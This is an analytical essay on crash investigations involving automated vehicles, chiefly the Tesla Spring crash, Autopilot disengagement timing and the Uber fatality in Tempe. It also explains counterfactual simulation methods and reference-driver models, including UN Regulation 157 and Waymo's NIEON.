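In April 2021 a Tesla Model S crashed in Spring, another suburb of Houston. The car left a residential road about 550 feet from its owner's home, hit a tree and caught fire, killing the owner and his passenger. This time the police were the first to point to the automation, saying they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Shepardson and Jin in *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use*.

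Within a month the police theory looked doubtful. NTSB (2021) described home security footage that showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting in beside him. The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage device and damaged the module that holds the crash data, but by October investigators had data from the event data recorder. NTSB (2021) used this data and an examination of the steering wheel to establish that both front seats were occupied at the time of the crash and that an impact had damaged the wheel. Fortune (2023) reported that the recorder also showed that the driver's seat belt was connected and that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity". The agency thought that the driver had probably moved to the back seat after the crash.

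A person in the driver's seat could still have been using Autopilot, so investigators had to rule that out. Shepardson and Jin reported that the car's data showed no use of Autopilot while the man owned it, up to the last transmission on the day of the crash. That record can't cover anything after the last transmission, but investigators also tested a matching car on the same road. Autosteer would not engage there because the road had no lane markings. Cruise control would engage only up to about 30 mph, and the crashed car had reached 67 mph. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

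A crash in Saratoga, California, in August 2020 was more like the Katy case. A Model 3 hit the back of a minivan while Autopilot was engaged and the driver was pressing the accelerator. The NTSB closed its investigation without taking any action, according to Reuters' *U.S. NTSB closes probe into fatal Tesla 2020 California crash*.

Despite that outcome, an override doesn't always clear the manufacturer. The driver in *Benavides* also had his foot on the accelerator with Autopilot engaged, and the jury still put 33% of the blame on Tesla. Similarly, NHTSA wrote in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable from the design. An override shows which input set the car's speed, but investigators still have to ask whether the system encouraged that input or should have responded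 to it.

### Disengagement just before impact

The same NHTSA document covers 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, or trucks protecting a work site. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Investigators who checked only whether Autopilot was on at impact could therefore have classed many of these cars as under human control.

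A driver can do very little in one second. A car at 70 mph covers about 103 feet in that time, and on a dry road it needs roughly 235 feet to stop under hard braking. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels another 154 feet before the brakes come on, so with only one second of warning they would hit the obstacle at full speed. In the crashes with available video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, so Autopilot was driving for most of the time in which someone could have prevented the crash. The driver was also supposed to be watching during those seconds, which affects how investigators divide the cause between driver and machine.

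NHTSA did not find that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off just before a crash to escape blame, although some people take the timing as a sign of this. A system may give up control because it has detected something it can't handle, and if it detected the hazard late, it would also give up control late.

Investigators also need to know why the system disengaged. A driver who brakes at the last moment to avoid a crash may cancel the automation by doing so, and the log will then show a human in control at impact. If the driver instead canceled the system 20 seconds earlier on a clear road and then drove into something, the automation probably had much less to do with the crash. A log that records only "on" or "off" can't distinguish these cases, so it should also record what triggered the change.

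NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses a 30-second reporting window, so it does not rely on whether the system was engaged at impact. A car at 70 mph travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. The window easily covers a disengagement in the last second and all 43 crashes that quickly followed a steering override. The agency kept the order in its current form in May 2026 and plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

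The window determines which crashes must be reported, and it is too broad to be a test of cause. The definition of "engaged" even includes an attempt to switch the system on that the car rejected. A manufacturer would have to report a serious enough crash that happened ten seconds after such an attempt, even if the driver had been driving by hand throughout. Counting such reports as crashes caused by automation would overstate the number.

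### Can the pedal reading be wrong?

Tesla relies mainly on the recorded pedal position to answer the claim that the Katy car accelerated by itself, but the car's own electronics produced that record. In an electric car, the pedal sends a signal to a computer that controls the motor. If the signal falsely indicated a pressed pedal, the car would speed up and record the pedal as pressed. The recorded speed and pedal position would then match even if the driver's foot was not on the pedal.

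A second reading of the same data doesn't remove this doubt. Covering Katy wrote that the NTSB had "independently confirmed" that the driver overrode the software. The agency did obtain electronic data from the car, which helps check whether Tesla reported the figures honestly, but both accounts depend on the same pedal sensors. Musk also argued, ABC News reported, that the car crashed at high speed, whereas Full Self-Driving goes slowly in residential areas. That describes how the software normally behaves, but the family allege that it malfunctioned.

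The sheriff's investigators looked for mechanical causes and found no stuck accelerator, no interference from a floor mat and no malfunction that would explain the crash. These findings make a trapped pedal very unlikely, but a later inspection would not necessarily detect a brief electronic fault.

Other evidence besides the recorded pedal position could settle the matter. Electronic accelerator pedals generally have two sensors, and if one fails, their signals will usually disagree, so investigators can check the raw signals and any stored fault codes. They can also test the car's pedal and computer on a bench. The soles of the driver's shoes may carry marks from a pedal, and injuries to the foot may show where it was at impact. Footage from inside the car could show whether he was upright or slumped, and a security camera might show whether the brake lights came on.

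Investigators described a steady increase in the pedal trace up to 100%, which looks more like a foot than a failed sensor, since a failed sensor's reading would be more likely to jump. The driver had also pressed the accelerator shortly before, and the car had responded normally. On the published evidence, his foot is a much more likely explanation than a failed sensor.

The lack of braking is harder to interpret because the driver said he had passed out. A driver whose car surges forward by itself would normally try to brake, so if he was awake, the untouched pedal is strong evidence against a software fault. If he was unconscious, it is almost no evidence either way, because he would not have braked whatever had made the car accelerate. Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, but they would not necessarily detect a brief faint or a moment of sleep.

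## How did investigators explain the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 traveling at 39 mph hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's self-driving cars, was testing the Volvo on a fixed route with one employee, a "vehicle operator", in the driver's seat.

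Unlike in the Katy case, nobody disputed that the software was driving. Uber's automated driving system (ADS) had controlled the car for 19 minutes when the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car about a foot from Herzberg.

Most of what investigators learned about the software came from its own log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report behind the final one, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The working group had three members: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Volvo's modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and their figures matched Uber's. But the investigators depended on Uber's data for how the software had classified Herzberg. Those data were damaging to Uber, which makes it less likely that the company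 had altered them in its favor.

### From first detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the lane to the left |
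| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and traveling along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
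| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounded; planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turned the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 350 feet away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later, close to the limit of its stated range. The automated driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and the problem was how its software interpreted what the sensors had detected.

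The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, called the tracking history, and from a goal that depended on the object's label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane. When the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and, with no record of movement, usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly as she walked toward the car's lane, and after most changes the software again predicted that she would stay where she was.

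The lost history does not explain everything. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to have some history, but it still predicted that she would travel up the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Even a stable label would not have helped much if it was wrong. Uber had not designed the software to expect jaywalkers, so the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

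It is less clear why the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB says at one point that the missing crosswalk explains both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions. Elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only lacked a goal for them, which leaves the wrong labels unexplained. The bicycle at her side may have confused the software, but investigators did not establish this.

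The speed in the table falls because the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next intersection, not because it was responding to Herzberg.

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking force faster than a set rate. It had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber called this feature action suppression, and added it because false alarms from the software could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the second began.

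After a built-in delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. So the operator's only warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

### The operator's account

The operator told NTSB investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet on which operators noted software problems. Phoenix New Times reported that she also told the police she had not been using either phone.

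The records do not support this. The tablet's log shows that she last used it about 19 minutes before the crash, and that it displayed nothing needing a response after that. A camera facing the driver's seat filmed her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and placing it at the bottom of the center console, below the tablet. Her streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. Fortune (2018) reported that the show was *The Voice* and that police, describing the video, said she appeared to "react and show a smirk or laugh at various points."

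The operator's gaze is better evidence than the tablet's log, because she could have looked at the screen without touching it. NTSB investigators found that she was looking toward the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The last look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

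The camera did not show the phone while the safety driver was looking at it, so investigators had to infer that she was watching the show. The inference is strong because the phone, the stream and her gaze all support it. The case went to prosecutors, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Why the video was misleading

Herzberg appears in the dashboard camera footage only about two seconds before the collision, her shoes first and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. The ADS's forward camera shows much the same. Someone who had seen only these recordings might conclude that no driver could have stopped in time.

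The footage from the two cameras is consistent, but both were filming a dark road and could be wrong in the same way. The NTSB judged that the dashcam, given its resolution and lens, probably did not show what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour over the following days found visibility considerably better than in the video. Five of the six streetlights near the crash site were working when officers arrived.

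Four days after the crash, the Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see someone in Herzberg's position. An officer of similar height, in similarly dark clothes, stood at various points along her likely path with a bicycle at her left side. Another officer drove the same Volvo toward the first officer at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 637 feet away when she stood just off the median curb. NTSB investigators worked out the line of sight from the driver's seat and found that nothing had blocked it during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

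The 637-foot result overstates the case that the operator should have seen Herzberg, because the officer driving in the test knew that someone would be standing there and had plenty of time to look. A driver at 44 mph who expects an empty road will usually notice a pedestrian later. The test is good evidence that a person could see her from far away, but it doesn't establish when an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

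### Would an attentive driver have avoided her?

The car was coming out of a long curve when its radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore assumed that an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was then 243 feet from where it hit her, and she had just entered the lane to its left.

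The distance a car needs to stop, once the brakes are fully on, is

d = v²/2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 29.6 feet per second per second. At 44.8 mph it was covering 65.7 feet per second. The braking distance is therefore 65.7² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 73 feet. Subtracting this from 243 feet leaves 170 feet, which the car would have covered in about 2.6 seconds. A driver who braked fully within that time would have stopped before reaching Herzberg's path.

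The NTSB's report gives the operator only 1.9 seconds. It doesn't show how it got that figure, but it puts the time needed to stop at 2.1 seconds, and subtracting that from 3.9 gives nearly the same result. The report's other limit, 3.5 seconds from the radar's first detection, is exactly 5.6 minus 2.1. This method gives the operator too little time, because 3.9 seconds is the time for a car that hardly slowed, and a braking car takes about twice as long to cover its last 73 feet as one at constant speed. The error favors the operator, so correcting it strengthens the finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

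Few drivers brake as hard as their car can. At a gentler 0.71 g, the available time falls to about 2.3 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would still have 0.8 seconds to notice Herzberg.

The Tempe police were more cautious about visibility than the NTSB. According to Phoenix New Times, they concluded that 85% of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet. To stop within that distance, a driver going 44 mph would have to react in about 1.1 seconds. One who took 1.5 seconds would still be going about 26 mph at impact. But Herzberg could have survived even if the car had not stopped, because she was walking out of its path. The police calculated that braking would have delayed the car by 0.57 seconds, in which she would have walked 2.64 feet, about six inches more than the 2.1 feet she needed to get clear. The case against the operator is therefore much stronger under the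 NTSB's assumptions than under those of the police.

Both calculations concern an attentive driver, but an operator supervising an ADS has a harder decision. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the car would react. But Uber also told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should shorten their reaction time. It also trained them with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers. The NTSB did not try to calculate the net effect.

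The formula also gives a rough estimate of how Uber's braking limits affected the outcome. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision. To stop from 43.2 mph, the car needed about 68 feet at 0.92 g, but about 88 feet at Uber's limit of 0.71 g. The software could not prevent the collision within that limit, but full braking, if it had taken hold at once, would have stopped the car about five feet short of Herzberg.

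Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at 0.71 g from the moment it recognized the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, and with that limit, the car would probably have hit her at about 30 mph.

### Volvo's automatic braking

The XC90 came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. The companies said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

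Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded. Its engineers created 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and angle within the range the videos suggested. They assumed the sensors worked perfectly, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing. In these conditions the system detected her as a collision risk at 164 feet, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 versions the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

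The 85% figure (17 out of 20) is not the probability that Herzberg would have survived. A proportion of simulated runs is a probability only if the runs fairly sample what could have happened. Volvo's engineers chose these 20 to cover a range of ways she might have walked, and the NTSB reports no estimate of how likely each was. Adding ten runs in which she walked more slowly might have changed the proportion without changing anything about the crash.

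The 20 runs also share their assumptions, so an error in one assumption would affect them all. If the real sensors would have recognized a woman pushing a bicycle at night only 70% of the time, the chance of avoiding her would drop from 85% to about 60%, even if all 20 walks were equally likely. The dashcam shows her looking over her shoulder toward the car about a second before impact, so she might have paused when she saw it braking instead of moving out of the way as she does in the simulation.

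Volvo had an interest in showing that its system would have worked, so tests by outsiders are valuable. Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The Tempe car was going faster than that, and slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. Thatcham's test is therefore more relevant. Based on its results, Volvo's system would probably have at least greatly reduced the speed of the impact.

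But Uber could not simply have left the system on that night. The car might have behaved unpredictably, because the radars interfered with each other and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. The relevant alternative is one in which the companies had already solved these problems. They solved them within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and programming rules for which system should take priority. So the alternative is realistic, though it would have required engineering work as well as a different decision.

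### Uber's later software

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It had also removed action suppression. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

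This is the most favorable result of the three tests and probably the weakest evidence about what could have happened in March. Uber ran the test itself, on software its engineers had revised knowing how the old version had failed. They had also made other changes, so we can't tell which one would have saved her. We also can't tell from the simulation how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily, which was the problem action suppression was meant to solve. Uber said false alarms had not increased after the changes, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was going 44 mph.

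The test better supports the narrower conclusion that the sensors had gathered enough information to identify Herzberg in time, but the old software failed to use it.

### The NTSB's findings

In its November 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that follows when an automated system rarely fails. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

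Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, and the NTSB concluded that her decision to cross was "possibly" due to its effects. It could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. The probable cause statement is firmer than these findings, because its list of contributing factors refers to her simply as "the impaired pedestrian".

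The place where she crossed may also have contributed to her death. Bricks in the median formed an X that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs. The NTSB did not list the bricks as a contributing factor, and it could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median.

### Safety culture as a cause

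The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organization manages safety. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that work.

Some of these shortcomings are clearly connected to the crash. Uber's cars had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so Uber knew that the problem existed. It fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash,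 who had completed the route 73 times and had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car about five months before the crash. Until then, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat and recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. After a tablet made this easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A second employee might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

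These are plausible counterfactuals, but nobody tested them the way Volvo and Uber tested theirs. Regular reviews would have caught the operator only if she had done the same thing on earlier shifts, and the report doesn't analyze those shifts. Some of the evidence about Uber's culture had no causal connection to the crash. For instance, the NTSB cites the company's failure to carry out its own drug-testing policy but also concludes that the operator was not impaired.

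Hindsight also makes the cause harder to judge, because after a death almost any organization's lapses look like warnings. Before the crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, which a manager could have found reassuring. Uber's knowledge that operators were using their phones is harder to excuse. It is the strongest evidence that poor oversight, as well as one employee's conduct, helped cause the death.

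### Why the operator came first

The three tests do not explain the order of the causes. The operator's distraction, the software's predictions and the missing automatic braking probably all pass the but-for test, since changing any one of them would probably have saved Herzberg or made the impact much less severe. Several findings identify flaws in the design, including the software's inability to predict her path, the lack of braking when it could only soften a collision, and the loss of Volvo's system. But these flaws appear in the statement of probable cause and the contributing factors only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment.

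This seems to be because the NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes. On this view, the operator's job was to guard against them. If a learner driver fails to notice a pedestrian while the instructor, who has a second brake pedal, is looking at a phone, many people would blame the instructor first. The operator had the same kind of duty, and she knew that Uber prohibited phone use.

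But the NTSB also expected operators to fail. It wrote in its report that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and it described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. If her failure was as foreseeable as the software's, it is hard to see why the NTSB named hers as the probable cause and treated the software's as background. The same evidence would support a probable-cause statement that began with Uber's decision to rely on one person, whose attention it rarely checked, to supervise a car whose emergency braking it had restricted.

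Complacency may not fully explain the operator's conduct. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during an uneventful drive. But she had completed the route dozens of times, which could have made her confident enough to start the show. Her conduct was clearly one of the causes, but evidence about what would have happened otherwise cannot establish whether it should rank above the design.

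Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement arguing that the crash was not an accident, because accidents are unforeseeable and this was "predictable and avoidable". He said that Uber's managers, as well as the operator, had been complacent, and argued that the managers removed the second employee because everything had been going so well. He also criticized NHTSA for relying on voluntary guidance. The NTSB's main report makes that criticism too, but the only government body its probable-cause statement names is Arizona's transportation department.

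### Other ways to analyze the crash

Researchers in accident analysis have tried to avoid ranking causes in this way. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) applied eight methods to the Tempe crash so they could recommend one for a proposed road collision investigation body in the United Kingdom.

The older methods break an accident into a sequence of events or failures. A fault tree, for example, starts with the accident and traces its causes backward through "and" and "or" gates. In a simple tree for Tempe, an "and" gate could join three events: Herzberg was in the car's path, the software did not avoid her, and the operator did not intervene. The collision required all three, so the tree gives no reason to call any one of them the main cause.

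Newer methods look at the whole system in which the accident happened. STAMP, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, including missing feedback. The Uber crash fits that description well, because managers had a rule against phones but seldom watched the camera footage that could show whether operators followed it. AcciMap, which grew out of work by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, arranges decisions and events by level, from governments down to equipment, and draws arrows to show which influenced which.

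The AcciMap for Tempe lists 19 people and organizations that could have influenced the outcome, along with 39 decisions, actions and events. It also covers politics more fully than the NTSB's probable-cause statement does. Stanton and colleagues described how California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits, and how Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. They drew up 21 possible recommendations, including new standards for road testing, two drivers in each car and a rule that phones go in the glovebox.

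They recommended AcciMap because it did best overall on their criteria, which included coverage of the whole system and ease of use. The ratings were largely their own judgments, and they acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether different analysts using such methods would reach the same results. An arrow in an AcciMap records an analyst's opinion that one thing influenced another. Unlike Volvo's simulation, it does not estimate what would have happened without that influence. AcciMap also did not capture how a system drifts from safe to unsafe over time, and Uber's move from two people in each car to one fits that description.

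The method's results also depend on the facts used. Stanton and colleagues worked from news reports and the NTSB's preliminary report. They wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended better lighting. The NTSB later found that the streetlights had been bright enough for the operator to see Herzberg.

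## How can anyone know what would have happened otherwise?

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash and Uber's rerun of it with newer software both tested a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. A crash happens only once, so investigators cannot observe the alternative. They reconstruct the crash in a model, change one thing, run the model again and compare the outcomes.

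Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used this method on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in the United States. In each one, a slower car abruptly moved into the volunteer's lane, and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar. They then replaced the volunteer's braking with a constant speed and reran the event with a simulated driver controlling the volunteer's car. The other car followed its recorded path.

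They also simulated every event with nobody braking. The cars collided in 24 of the 38 runs. Without that check, a researcher might have credited a simulated driver with preventing 38 collisions when only 24 would have happened.

### Compared with what?

Investigators using this method must choose what to put in the machine's place, and their choice can change the answer. A nonfatal collision in Santa Monica, California, illustrates this. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty robotaxi was driving past a school on the morning of January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of waiting traffic and crossed quickly behind a large SUV into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi, which was going 17 mph, braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

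The robotaxi belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car hit her at under 6 mph and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

At least four comparisons are possible here:

- **No machine.** Without the robotaxi on that street, the girl would probably have crossed unharmed. But this comparison makes almost every vehicle in a collision a cause, so it says little about the software.
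- **A better machine.** A robotaxi that crept past lines of waiting cars outside schools would probably have missed her or stopped. This comparison bears on whether Waymo designed its software well.
- **An attentive human.** If Waymo's model is right, the software made the collision milder than it would have been with such a driver at the wheel.
- **A typical human.** Some drivers would have gone past the school at 10 mph, some at the 25 mph limit, and some while looking at a phone. The answer is a range of outcomes with a probability for each.

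All four answers could be correct at once, so investigators who say the machine did or did not cause the injury also need to say which alternative they are comparing against.

### The UN's reference drivers

Simulating an "attentive human" requires a reference driver, a model that defines in numbers how such a person would have reacted. UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, contains two such models. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, offers them as guidance for deciding which crashes a "competent and careful" human driver could have prevented.

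One of them reacts after a fixed delay. It treats another car as cutting in once that car strays more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and its braking builds to 0.774 g over another 0.6 seconds. It brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

Suppose the automated car is going 60 km/h (37 mph) and a car going 30 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 8.3 meters every second. It closes by 9.6 meters before the model driver starts to brake and by about 7 meters more before the two speeds match. If the other car cuts in less than about 16.5 meters ahead, the model driver hits it and the crash counts as unpreventable. At 20 meters the model driver avoids the crash, so it counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too.

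"Unpreventable" here means only that a human could not have prevented the crash. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of these crashes, so a better machine might still have made a difference.

The regulation's other reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on their 38 near-crashes. The fixed-delay driver braked in 34 of them. In 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer, with a median delay of half a second across the 34, and it crashed in three. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

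The volunteers' perfect record is partly due to selection, since the researchers studied only near-crashes. But only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so leaving them out probably made little difference. The volunteers were also not especially careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, and the researchers thought the sample was closer to average or worse drivers than to competent and careful ones.

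These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use the models after a death. Investigators who relied on the fixed-delay driver could clear a machine of a crash that ordinary people would have avoided, while using the Fuzzy Safety Model could lead them to blame it for one that no human would have foreseen.

### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a consistently attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

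NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation. Researchers watch recordings of real emergencies and mark when the surprising event begins and when it has become unmistakable. They then fit a statistical model that predicts a driver's response time from the time between those two points. NIEON therefore reacts sooner to a car that speeds through a red light than to one that edges out of a side street. Once it reacts, it can swerve, and it can brake at up to 8.3 m/s² (0.85 g). *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes this braking as similar to that of the Japanese model behind the UN's fixed-delay driver.

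The model uses a single response time for each situation, and Scanlon and colleagues noted that a different time would represent a better or worse driver. Whoever sets the response time therefore decides how hard the test is.

NIEON also takes over only when an emergency has begun, at whatever speed and position Waymo's software has reached. The comparison therefore tests how well the software responds to an emergency and doesn't show whether a careful person would have avoided getting into one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a new software release that had more simulated collisions than the one before it. Relative to NIEON, the increase was only one collision, because the software's new behavior had also changed when NIEON began to react.

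The assumption that the human starts at the car's speed matters in the Santa Monica case. Waymo's post doesn't name its driver model, but it describes a human "in this same situation", presumably also going 17 mph. If both drivers brake at NIEON's maximum, the braking formula used for Tempe gives about 10 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph and less than 4 feet to slow from 17 to 14. The human would therefore have started braking about 6 feet, or a quarter of a second, later than the software.

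If the same human driver, with the same reaction time, had been traveling at 12 mph and the car had been in the same place when the girl appeared, it would have stopped before reaching her. This holds if the driver took longer than about 0.3 seconds to react, as people facing a surprise almost always do. At the 25 mph limit, the driver would have reached her path before starting to brake.

There were reasons to go slower. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The robotaxi was also only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo's comparison is evidence that its software reacted faster than an attentive human would have, but it can't show that 17 mph was a sensible speed. The NTSB's preliminary report did not determine a cause.

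### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo has also applied the method to deaths. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area where Waymo was running its robotaxi service.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 crashes for which there was enough evidence, using police reports, photographs, event data recorders and similar material. The firm did not know who would run the simulations or why. The team then dropped roles that Waymo's car could not sensibly take, such as those of motorcyclists and of drivers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes.

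The team replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. Sometimes this was the initiator, whose unexpected move had started the sequence, and sometimes the responder, who had to react. If the original driver had been speeding and the software kept to the limit, it might have reached the junction seconds later, after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither took avoiding action.

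| Role the software took | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind.

The software's perfect score as initiator is not very surprising, because many of the original drivers had run red lights, failed to yield or drifted out of their lanes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one simulation in which the software avoided a fatal crash by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at a red light. This is still a sound counterfactual, because the victim would very probably have lived if the driver had obeyed the signal.

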